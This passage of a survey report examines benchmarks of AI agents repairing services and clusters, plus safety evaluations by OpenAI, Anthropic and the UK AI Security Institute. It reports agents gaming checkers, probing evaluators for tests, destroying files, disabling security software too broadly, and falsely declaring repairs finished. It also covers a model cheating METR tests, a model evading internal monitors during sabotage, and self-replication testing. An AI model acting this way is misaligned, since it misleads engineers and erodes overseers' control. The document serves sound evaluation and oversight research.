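In 340 of the 672 runs, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a backlog of delayed jobs was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often the agent had fixed the cause of the fault but not the damage it left behind, such as duplicate or inconsistent records. Most of these services didn't recover during the three minutes of checking.

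Another 329 runs failed a safety check. In 145 of them the agent moved the database maintenance to another unsafe time, and in 38 it repaired the connection limit and then raised it too far. The developers describe these agents as undoing their own success, but some may never have succeeded, because the count records only whether an agent took the right actions, not whether it chose the right values.

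Agents that declared the job finished within two minutes of their last correct change passed 71.7% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed only 18.6% of the time. Many agents kept changing things while they waited, and those that made further changes after a full fix passed less often (53.0%, against 69.6%). The developers found that faster finishers did better within eleven of the twelve tasks they could compare, so hard tasks don't explain the whole difference. But the comparison can't rule out that some runs took longer because they were already going badly. The developers advise leaving the repair alone and watching the service under load.

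A side experiment shows how an agent can sincerely report a repair that didn't last. The team altered one task so that a hidden process restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. An engineer reading the report would see a test that had passed. To close the incident safely, she would also need measurements taken over several minutes and after a restart. Software can collect those without the agent's help, as the benchmark's checker does.

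In some runs, agents tried to satisfy the checker instead of repairing the service. The developers can't say how often this happened. They had four models review the same 2,272 runs, and the share they flagged as suspicious or worse ranged from 15% (Claude Opus 5) to 68% (GPT-6 Astra). The developers say people need to review more of the runs. The reviews don't affect the pass rates.

### Why more reasoning helped so little

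Eight of the models have the same five effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, their combined pass rate rose only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Because there are just 20 tasks, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 13.8. More effort seemed to raise the pass rate by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and to lower it slightly on tasks with one.

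The developers' explanation is that an agent at any setting still stops once the alarm clears. The agent has to observe whether the service is still healthy three minutes later or after a restart, and it can't learn this by thinking longer about the data it already has. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A direct test would make the agent wait, restart the service and measure again before it could finish.

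Such a change to the harness would take little work and might raise the scores considerably without any improvement in the models, as harness changes did on ITBench-AA.

### A right diagnosis with a wrong repair

In SREGym, many repairs worked even though the agent's diagnosis was wrong. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, correct diagnoses followed by wrong repairs, in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* They recorded 302 incidents in Online Boutique, one of the shops in SRE-Marathon, and gave the evidence to language models. Each model had to name the faulty program and the type of fault, then propose a repair by choosing an operation and what to apply it to. The researchers compared each proposal with a list of valid repairs for that incident.

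When a retrieval system supplied relevant material, five models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families found the faulty program in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the program and the type of fault, its repair was invalid 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. Without retrieval, 59.1% to 75.3% of such repairs were invalid.

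About two-thirds of the invalid repairs used the wrong operation. For example, a model might restart a program when the problem was a traffic rule that sent requests to the wrong place. Another 30% used a plausible operation but had an incomplete or badly formed plan.

Faults in DNS, the system that programs use to look up one another's addresses, account for much of the gap. They made up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models proposed a valid repair for any of them, although the models nearly always found the affected program. On the remaining incidents, the best model, GLM, was right about 88% of the time. Qi and colleagues report that Qwen's plans for DNS faults often did not specify which dependency to repair, which was a required detail. Some of the failures may therefore be partly due to how the models filled in the answer.

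The researchers also carried out Qwen's repairs on a live cluster, and all 146 that were on the valid list restored the service. They counted a recovery only if the repair was already on that list, so the replay doesn't show whether any of the other 156 would have worked.

So an engineer reviewing a repair also can't approve it just because the diagnosis is right. She has to judge the proposed command itself, which requires knowing what it will do to this particular system.

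### How human administrators compare

Incident-Arena, like SREGym and SRE-Marathon, has no human baseline. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has one for its 106 scenarios, which use live databases in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system. Each repair had to restore the database or remove the fault without breaking safety rules. Human database administrators safely repaired 99 of the 106 scenarios (93.4%), while the best automated system safely repaired 19 (17.9%).

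Six of the automated systems were based on foundation models (large general-purpose models), and two were specialised database agents running GPT-5.5. The published summary doesn't name the one that scored 17.9%. All eight predate GPT-6 Astra, and each had one attempt per scenario, so the gap may be smaller now. How much of it reflects skill also depends on how many administrators took part and how much time they had. Still, a few lucky runs can't explain a difference of 75 percentage points.

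Across all eight systems, 19.6% of runs achieved the required recovery, but only 12.4% did so safely. More than a third of the recoveries broke a safety rule, which fits the evidence from Incident-Arena that checking only for recovery overstates how well agents perform.

A case from a newer benchmark, *DiagDBench* (2026), gives some idea of what the administrators know that agents don't. A long-running transaction and repeated background jobs were blocking other work in a film database. An agent running GPT-6 Astra inspected the locks, ended some of the sessions and refreshed the database's statistics, but after ten rounds the database was only modestly faster.

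A human administrator who reviewed the run had three criticisms. Ending active sessions could disrupt somebody's work, so the agent should have coordinated with the owners of that work. The agent kept removing connections as new ones replaced them, when it should have traced them to the program sending them. It also treated removing the symptoms as a recovery, although the database was still slow. An administrator would have gone on to check the database's settings and its use of shared resources. This reviewer would have had good reasons to refuse the repair if asked to approve it, and would have known what to do instead.

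## InfraBench: administering the kind of machinery that research clusters use

Most of the benchmarks above test whether agents can keep a shop, a booking site or a chat service running. AI researchers mostly use a different kind of system, a cluster where people share storage and submit long computing jobs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the work of looking after one. It gives AI agents 12 administration tasks, which include repairing a job scheduler, building a storage system and turning a physical server back on. The paper dates from August 2026 and has since been revised.

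### Slurm, Ceph and remote power control

Slurm shares a cluster among its users. A researcher submits a job and requests, say, eight machines with GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) for two days. Slurm puts the job in a queue, and when enough machines are free, it reserves them and starts the job. Administrators set limits on how much each group may use. They can also "drain" a faulty machine so that Slurm sends it no new jobs.

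Ceph combines the disks of many servers into one storage system. It usually keeps copies of the data on several servers, so that no data is lost when one disk breaks.

Remote power control relies on a small second computer inside a server, which keeps running when the server itself has crashed or is switched off. An administrator can connect to it over the network and turn the server on or off with a standard set of commands called IPMI.

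Some AI developers use this machinery. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster for developing language models that runs on Slurm, and Google Cloud offers managed training clusters that also use Slurm. Others use different systems. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Laguna models run jobs on up to about 10,000 processors with Kubernetes and a scheduler they wrote themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions storage from the company VAST. An agent that does well on InfraBench would therefore know the machinery of some AI clusters but would have to learn that of others.

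### How the tasks work

Gao and colleagues based the tasks on interviews with people who run computing infrastructure at three university centers and a wireless research testbed, and on bug reports, cloud documentation and research prototypes. Four tasks concern Cassandra, a database spread over several machines, and two concern Ceph. The others cover remote power, a file server with degraded disks, two smaller databases, Slurm, and Pelican, a system for sharing scientific data.

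In the Slurm task, the scheduler's settings have drifted from what they should be. The cluster uses Puppet, a program that keeps machines' settings in line with a central description. If an agent corrects a setting only on the machine itself, Puppet may later change it back.

The agent has full administrator rights and the tools a human operator would have. It usually gets 30 minutes, and nobody approves its commands. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. Every attempt starts on a freshly built system, and any damage the agent does counts against it.

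They define four checks, which together follow a repair through its life:

- *Immediate*: compares the system before and after, to see whether the agent achieved what the task asked for.
- *Live*: keeps work running on the system, or tests it at intervals, to catch slow deterioration.
- *Restart*: restarts the service or machine to see whether the repair survives.
- *Decommission*: looks for things that should be gone, such as unwanted resources or the record of an open incident.

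The current tasks use these checks unevenly.

### Mean scores and perfect attempts

Most tasks have between 4 and 26 individual checks, and an attempt earns partial credit for those it passes. Harder checks count for more. If a share *p* of all attempts passed a check, its weight is

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

A check that every agent passed has a weight of 0.1, and one that no agent passed has a weight of 1.1. In Gao and colleagues' example, an agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53, compared with 0.875 under equal weights. The mean score averages these weighted scores over all 12 tasks. Perfect completion is the share of attempts that passed every check.

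The table shows seven of the 18 combinations:

| Model and harness | Mean score | Perfect attempts (of 36) | Tasks perfect at least once (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 89.2% | 28 (77.8%) | 10 |
| Grok 4.5, Cursor CLI | 84.3% | 27 (75.0%) | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 83.1% | 26 (72.2%) | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 77.2% | 23 (63.9%) | 9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini CLI | 75.5% | 24 (66.7%) | 9 |
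| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 52.6% | 13 (36.1%) | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 45.5% | 13 (36.1%) | 6 |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the best agent in SREGym, but it came 16th of 18 in InfraBench. The same harness with Fable 5 completed more than twice as many attempts perfectly. The benchmarks have different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents can now do much better than the SREGym results show.

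Fable 5 left something wrong in eight of its 36 attempts, so its mean score of 89.2% overstates how often it finished a job completely. Judging by the published scores, six of those eight attempts were on the Slurm and Pelican tasks, where it never got a perfect result. On the other ten tasks, it was perfect in 28 of 30 attempts.

### Work left over after a repair

Slurm and Pelican are also the only tasks that supplied data on cleanup. Gao and colleagues sorted the checks by what they test. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. These percentages come from different sets of tasks, so they don't describe the same repairs at successive stages.

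The cleanup figure mostly reflects one task. Of its 486 results, 432 come from Slurm, where agents passed 44%, and the other 54 come from Pelican, where they passed one. Weighting the two tasks equally would give a pass rate of about 23%. Agents cleaned up poorly in both tasks, but two tasks are too few to show how well they clean up in general.

The leftovers in the Slurm task include remnants of software packages and scheduler limits that are still wrong. A wrong limit may matter because limits are one way people restrict how much computing a user or an AI system can use. If the limit had risen, an agent that restored the service without correcting the limit would leave that restriction weaker, even though nobody had decided to weaken it.

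Agents also missed settings that were hard to see. In one Ceph task, a setting on an individual disk slows the rebuilding of lost copies, and it can stay in place after the agent has made the visible repairs. Attempts by 15 of the 18 combinations left hidden settings like this in place. Gao and colleagues think the common cause is that agents stop at a visible sign of success, much as they did in Incident-Arena. An operator could probably correct some of this by giving the agent a checklist to complete before finishing.

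### The Pelican incident

The Pelican task recreates an incident at a university computing center. Pelican lets research institutions share large collections of data. A server called an origin supplies the data, caches keep copies of it, and a central registry records which origins to trust. In the incident, staff had rebuilt an origin, which gave it a new identity. The registry still held the key for the old identity, so the system no longer trusted the origin and users couldn't get their data.

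To repair this, an agent has to bring the registry into line with the new key, get the cache and the routing service working again, and close the incident. The agents went wrong in three ways:

- Some saw the origin listed as "approved" and looked no further. They hadn't compared the keys, and the outdated record stayed in the registry.
- Some corrected the key but made another server unreachable in the process, so a test download still failed.
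- The strongest attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks. Users could get their data again, but a marker showing that the incident was open remained.

Gao and colleagues report one attempt, by Grok 4.5, that closed the incident completely. Sonnet 4.6 may also have removed the marker once, because its average on this task was 0.59 and an attempt that leaves the marker in place seems to earn at most 0.50. The check for removing the marker carries about half the marks because so few attempts passed it.

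Giving a marker that much weight may be partly unfair. Gao and colleagues keep the grading criteria out of the agent's instructions. If the instructions didn't mention the marker, an agent had to guess that this center expects whoever repairs a fault to close the record as well, which a new employee might also miss.

Leaving an incident record open is also the safer mistake for human control, because somebody will probably notice it and ask whether the incident is really over. That decision is one of the steps where people hold control, and InfraBench gives full marks only to an agent that takes the step itself. A higher score on this check would therefore mean that agents had become better at something an organization might prefer to leave to a person. It would be reassuring only if the agents also closed incidents at the right time, and in Incident-Arena they usually declared the job done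 even when they had made only part of the repair.

Before a registry accepts a new key, someone should check that it belongs to the rebuilt server and not to an intruder imitating it. At a real center, an agent might need a person's approval for this step, since accepting the key amounts to granting a credential. In the benchmark, the agent has permission to change the record, and nobody else reviews the change.

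Step-by-step review might not have been practical, because one attempt at this task ran to 1,630 steps, or almost one a second if it kept to the usual time limit.

### What the agents did along the way

An agent can reach the correct final state by a bad method, so Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of the 16,511 commands in the logs. In 22 of these, the agent was probing the evaluator, usually by looking for the tests that would grade it. Three others destroyed files, and two switched off a security program much more broadly than the task needed.

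Gao and colleagues kept the affected attempts in the results. Fable 5 has complete logs and no flags, so there is no sign that probing explains its lead. By July, Gao and colleagues had publicly posted five of the tasks, including their checks. Developers may train on these, so later models may have less need to probe.

The low number of flags is weak evidence that agents are safe. Logs exist for only 515 of the 648 planned attempts, and one combination has a log for just 1 of its 36 attempts. Gao and colleagues kept the reviewer's flags but no full record of what it had examined and passed, so it may never have assessed some of the unflagged commands. The review also took place after the attempts, so it couldn't have stopped any command.

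One of the database tasks suggests that the flags miss a lot. The database has lost recent changes, and the agent can recover them only from a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database normally can make the software discard the data the agent needs from that file, so a careful administrator copies it first. Agents from 13 of the 18 combinations used diagnostic tools in a way that could destroy this kind of evidence, yet the review flagged only three destructive actions on files in the whole benchmark.

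This matters to anyone who decides which commands an agent may run without asking. A common approach is to allow commands that only read and require approval for those that change something. An engineer who knows this software would require approval for opening a database, even just to look at it, but one who doesn't might write a rule that allows it, because it seems only to read.

### Remote power and physical repair

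Nearly every combination solved the power task, which Gao and colleagues rate as easy. This shows that an agent can switch on a physical server when its power controls are available to the agent as software. InfraBench doesn't test whether an agent could deal with a burnt-out power supply, because no task requires replacing a part, and even the file server with degraded disks runs on virtual machines.

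Still, a restart solves many hardware problems. On SAKURAONE, GPU faults were the most common failure, and restarting the affected machine resolved most faults within minutes. Google Cloud checks the health of machines in its training clusters during a job and automatically replaces any that fail. Customers can also report suspected hardware faults through a software interface, so they can have a machine replaced by sending a command, although somebody still has to repair the broken one. When machines failed in the Beam developers' training runs, the cause was usually a power fault, which their provider likewise fixed for them.

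So the human chokepoint in hardware may be shifting from the people who run a cluster to the technicians in the building, who can refuse to install a part but usually know little about what the machines are computing.

Remote power control can also stop a machine that no longer responds to anything else. An organization that lets an agent restart servers therefore has reason to give its staff separate access that the agent can't change.

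### GPU clusters and training runs

InfraBench doesn't cover the most distinctive parts of AI infrastructure. Its servers have two ordinary eight-core processors each, and no task involves GPUs or a large training run. It also lacks managed cloud services, though Gao and colleagues plan to add them when they expand the benchmark to between 40 and 60 tasks. They tested models from nine companies, but none from OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra leads Incident-Arena.

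In a large training run, thousands of GPUs each do part of a calculation, exchange results, and wait for one another before continuing. If one stalls, the rest wait, and a healthy GPU may be the first to report an error, so the hard part is often finding which machine to remove. *SCOUT* (2026) cites a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs that had 100 to 230 critical failures a week.

Engineers have automated some of this without language models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one holding up the job. It takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs. In *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026) describe an agent that follows a fixed procedure to investigate stalled training, with some direction from an engineer. They say only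 a few engineers become expert at this work, while their colleagues lose days relearning it. If agents do most of this work, even fewer people may learn it.

Apart from private tests that some AI developers run on their own research systems, no benchmark seems to test whether an agent can repair a GPU cluster or rescue a failed training job. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) reports that researchers have tested diagnosis on real incidents in AI clusters but haven't tested the repairs that should follow. A similarly named benchmark, *infra-bench-v1*, does use GPUs, but its 20 tasks involve engineering work such as writing and tuning GPU code.

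The closest thing to a test of monitoring training is *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which gave language models the records of 100 failed training runs and 200 healthy ones, at up to four points in each run, and asked them whether the run would fail. The failures were in the training itself, such as a sudden jump in the error that the run is meant to reduce, and not in the hardware. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the models caught 22% to 36% of the failures. Adding the predictions of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 to a set of simple numerical measures did not clearly improve on the measures alone.

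*AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scheduling by giving agents a stream of up to 20 computing tasks to complete on one small shared machine. On the larger sets, Claude Opus 5 earned 75.5% of the available credit when it did each task separately and 62.5% when the tasks arrived over time. Two other models left many tasks unstarted. A fixed rule of running two tasks at a time came within four points of the best agent-managed policy. The test was far smaller than a cluster shared by hundreds of researchers, but it gives no reason to think that agents would schedule jobs better than Slurm does.

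A benchmark for training clusters would also have to leave out the failures that ordinary software already handles. The Laguna developers say their training jobs normally recover without an engineer. On Beam, people sometimes had to step in, for example to stop a program that kept crashing or to mark a machine as unhealthy when the automation was too slow to do it. Testing agents on such cases would show whether they can do the work that people still do.

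## Operations-like tests in safety assessments

Organizations that assess AI models for serious risks mostly run their own tests instead of the benchmarks above, and a few of those tests resemble operations work. OpenAI has tested whether its models can explain failures that delayed its own research. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other machines, and Anthropic has published a score for diagnosing outages. Only the institute presents its results as evidence about loss of control.

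### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is a set of 20 research and engineering problems, each of which delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The name refers to the fact that each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. OpenAI published scores on it in August 2025, in the system card for GPT-5. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

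The model gets the relevant code and the records of the failed or faulty run, and must explain what went wrong. The cause might be a subtle bug, or a change that made the software slower. For example, a model in training might start to improve more slowly after an engineer changes how the program loads its data. The model being tested would have to connect the slowdown with that change, even if colleagues had changed many other things that week. Like ITBench-AA, this is a snapshot test of diagnosis, because the model doesn't have to repair anything.

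The scores were very low, and OpenAI then stopped reporting them:

| System card | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2% for the best model |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | On par with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5.8% for the best of three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | None, test dropped |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None, test dropped |

With 20 problems, a score of 2% means the model solved less than half a problem per run on average, and 5.8% means it solved just over one. The test could hardly distinguish between models at this level. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the best of the three models was GPT-5.3-Codex, which is older than GPT-5.5.

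These scores helped OpenAI decide whether a model had reached "High" capability in AI self-improvement, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI defines High in this area as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer. In the GPT-5.2-Codex card, OpenAI concluded from this test and three others that it could rule out that level. A finding of High can lead to more safeguards, as when OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that area. But the cards don't give a score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A at which a model would count as High in self-improvement.

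OpenAI dropped the test with GPT-5.6, saying that a review had found some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats this explanation. OpenAI hasn't said how many problems were affected. If half were unsolvable, the best score would rise from 5.8% of all problems to 11.6% of the solvable ones, which is still low.

OpenAI cited low scores as evidence that its models were not yet dangerous. An unsolvable problem can only lower a score, so this flaw made the models look safer than they were. It probably didn't change the conclusion, since three other tests supported it.

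Even without the flaw, OpenAI-Proof Q&A would have been a late warning that people were losing their role in this work, because OpenAI chose problems that had taken its own staff a day or more to solve. A model could fail all of them and still handle most of the faults that engineers see in an ordinary week. People might have stopped dealing with those easier faults long before a model did well on the test.

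### The debugging test that OpenAI kept

OpenAI still uses a similar test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which has 41 real bugs from its research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The test also includes six tasks in which a model, without being told what to look for, has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a badly built training environment that researchers had found in real experiments.

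GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this test in April 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 78.05% for Astra, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, and said this was still below its indicative threshold for High. A score that reached the threshold would therefore count towards a decision to rate a model High.

The April card shows how much scores depend on the choice of problems and the grading. The best model scored 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, while GPT-5.5 scored about 50% on the debugging test, although both tests involve finding the cause of failures in OpenAI's own research. The debugging problems were probably easier, and OpenAI may also have graded them more generously. When OpenAI analysed GPT-5.5's results by problem length, it counted as a success any help that would have got the researcher moving again, including a partial explanation. If Astra's 78% rests on the same standard,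 it shows that the model is very useful to a researcher who can complete the diagnosis, but not that OpenAI could do without the researcher.

OpenAI's other current self-improvement tests have less to do with operations. Models write fast code for OpenAI's own processors, for instance, or try to speed up the training of a small language model on a single GPU. OpenAI cautions that success on the small training task doesn't show that a model could design and operate a training run at the largest scale. So the company's published tests don't measure whether an agent can keep such a run going, and neither do InfraBench and the other public benchmarks.

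### The UK institute's self-replication tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks abilities that an AI system would need before people could lose control of it. One is self-replication, in which a system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing resources, starting a copy on them, and keeping that copy in place. Some of the tasks involve getting and running cloud machines, which makes RepliBench the clearest case of a safety body using infrastructure skill as evidence about loss of control.

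UK AISI reported results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The UK government stressed in its announcement of these findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), that they came from controlled tests and not real-world use.

AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A system with an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four parts would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The true chances are uneven, as the best models did better at obtaining money and computing resources than at starting a copy and keeping it in place.

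Low scores on RepliBench are more informative than high ones. UK AISI explains that if a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own, so failure supports a "safety case", an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. Success on every task wouldn't prove that the model could replicate. The rise from 5% to 60% has therefore weakened one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that models can now replicate on their own.

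AISI found models weakest at the stages closest to site reliability work. A copied model is a service that somebody has to keep running, so a high score on SREGym or InfraBench may be relevant here. AISI doesn't make this link when it presents the scores.

A low replication score is weak evidence about nominal chokepoints. An agent that repairs a company's cluster doesn't need to obtain machines or credentials, because the company supplies both. It could fail every RepliBench task while the engineers who approve its changes gradually lost the ability to judge them. RepliBench mostly tests abilities relevant to active loss of control, and passive loss of control could develop without any of them.

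The 60% figure is more than a year old, and today's models would probably score higher. AISI has newer results on attacking computer networks, a different skill that also involves long sequences of actions across several machines. According to OpenAI, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI again warned that the test environment was smaller and simpler than a real company's.

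OpenAI reported that METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, considered GPT-5 unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication". METR based this mainly on the length of the software tasks the model could complete and on background information from OpenAI, not on a test of infrastructure work.

### An outage benchmark in Anthropic's system card

Public SRE benchmarks hardly appear in safety documents. The exception is OpenRCA, a snapshot test with 335 failures from the systems of a telecoms company, a bank and an online marketplace. For each failure, the model has to name the component where it began, the time it started and the cause.

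Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model fully solved 117 of the benchmark's 335 failures (34.9%), compared with 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored zero on 136 failures, so it got part of the answer in the other 82. Anthropic calls the benchmark "a simplified proxy" because it does little to test reasoning about failures across long chains of interdependent services, such as the retry storm in SREGym.

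Anthropic put this result in the capabilities chapter, between tests of command-line work and customer service. It notes that many of the abilities in that chapter are relevant to safety, but it doesn't say what an OpenRCA score would imply about safety. The score's main purpose seems to be to help customers choose a model for their operations teams.

To assess autonomy under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the thresholds on short tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those scores to decide. It relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job with current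 or near-future tools.

Anthropic's summary of this judgment doesn't mention OpenRCA. The sixteen employees were a small and not very independent panel, but they could consider things a benchmark leaves out, such as whether the model works well with colleagues over several weeks. Some of them thought Opus 4.6 would qualify with sufficiently powerful software around it. The large gains from adapting the harness on ITBench-AA make that view more plausible.

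Anthropic prepared the risk report anyway because the answer was uncertain. In the report, it described the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible".

The system card comes closest to the idea of a nominal chokepoint in a disclosure unrelated to OpenRCA. Anthropic's staff, working under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating the model. Anthropic warned that as models improve and deadlines stay short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that a misaligned model could use this to influence its own evaluation. It didn't think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Still, in this infrastructure work, people approve an agent's changes and may be losing the ability to judge them. Anthropic learned of the problem by looking at how its staff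 worked, and no diagnosis score would have revealed it.

Other developers seem to report even less. A June 2026 copy of LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, which collects published scores, lists a result only for Opus 4.6. Such sites can miss results, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Astra card includes a public benchmark called SRE-Bench, but it tests software reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) rather than site reliability engineering. OpenAI uses it to assess cyberattack skills, and the model solved 99.2% of the problems at least once in four attempts.

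A search of system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic and reports from AISI found no case in which a score on OpenRCA, ITBench or SREGym triggered a safeguard or counted as evidence of loss of control. The search didn't cover Google DeepMind's system cards, and developers may use such scores in unpublished assessments.

### Who can check the scores, and what depends on them

The tests in safety assessments and the public SRE benchmarks have roughly opposite strengths:

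| Tests | Who sets the tasks | Can outsiders check the results? | Does a score affect a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A and the debugging test | OpenAI, from its own failures | No, the tasks are private | Yes, as part of the judgment on High |
| RepliBench | AISI | Partly, since AISI is independent of the developers | It can support or weaken a safety case |
| OpenRCA, ITBench and SREGym | University and company researchers | Largely, where the tasks are public | No known case |

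Private tests have advantages. The problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A come from a leading developer's own research systems, where losing human control would matter a great deal, and models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But nobody outside OpenAI could discover that some of the problems were unsolvable, and the test remained in use until the company reviewed it. By contrast, outsiders can find the flaws in AIOpsLab's task list themselves and discount the scores accordingly.

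A public test loses value when models learn its answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of cyberattack skills, but OpenAI suspects the result is inflated because the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then succeeded with another it remembered. So OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff. An SRE benchmark could similarly use recent outages, provided the companies involved withheld their postmortems until after the test.

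Giving outside evaluators access doesn't guarantee a usable number either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a software task takes a person when the model can complete it half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test. R&D World reported an estimate of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust and relied on other evidence to judge that the model would not fully automate AI research.

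Tests of cyberattack skills have led to action. OpenAI combined benchmark scores with experts' tests of real software and concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. Its framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, tightened access and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. These documents set no comparable threshold for an agent's skill at repairing clusters, although an agent trusted with repairs may already have the access an attacker would have to break in to get.

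One of OpenAI's safeguards also depends on staff who can do a kind of on-call work. Software monitors Astra's use of tools inside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour and pages staff, who can stop Astra's work. The value of this safeguard depends on whether the person paged can tell what the agent was doing and whether stopping it is safe. The alert may also never come, because OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's capability tests measure the model and don't measure how well staff would respond to a page.

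## What operators let agents do in production

In all of these tests, the builders decided in advance what the agent could access or change. A company that runs an agent on its live services must decide this itself, including whether the agent may change anything without asking.

### Capability and authority

An agent's capability (what it is able to do) may not match its authority (what its operator permits it to do). An agent that could repair the payment program in two minutes may have a credential that only lets it read logs, while a much weaker agent may have an administrator's password.

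Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority at level *k* with three sets, which in simplified notation are

A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k)

R contains the read-only tools, W the tools that change something, and G the gates that the agent can't bypass, such as a policy check or a person's approval. The formula doesn't include the model, so the agent's authority changes when an operator removes an approval step but not when the operator installs a better model.

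Zhao and colleagues define five levels, according to the most an agent does without a new human decision:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out every action |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Approve its conclusions and make every change |
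| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or carry out an action that somebody has approved | Authorise the action |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions |

Their rule is that an agent's authority should rise only when an evaluation at the same level shows that services recover and the side effects are acceptable. They rank evaluations by how closely each resembles real operation. The lowest uses recorded data. Next come replays of real incidents, then a test system that the agent can change, then shadow mode, in which the agent works on live incidents but can't change anything. The highest is a canary, in which the agent makes narrow, reversible changes to a small part of the real service.

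SREGym and Incident-Arena are test systems of this kind. Under the rule, an agent that scored 90% on either would qualify for a trial in shadow mode, but not for permission to repair a bank's payment service unsupervised.

The rule is hard to follow because nobody can measure how safe an agent's changes are in production without letting it make some. Zhao and colleagues found less evidence for systems with more authority. Of the 22 systems they audited, 14 were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two, STRATUS and Nissist, at L4. The evidence for STRATUS comes from benchmarks. The evidence for Nissist, which carries out steps from troubleshooting guides, comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents.

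Only one system in their wider review, Narya, had a controlled comparison in production. Narya is an older system that predicts failures without a language model and moves customers' work to avoid them. Its developers measured the outcome over fifteen months, which was possible largely because Narya chooses from a small set of actions whose results are easy to count.

The audit covers research systems but not the commercial agents that cloud companies now sell. Two of those agents, one from Microsoft and one from Amazon, already work at L3 or above.

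### Azure SRE Agent

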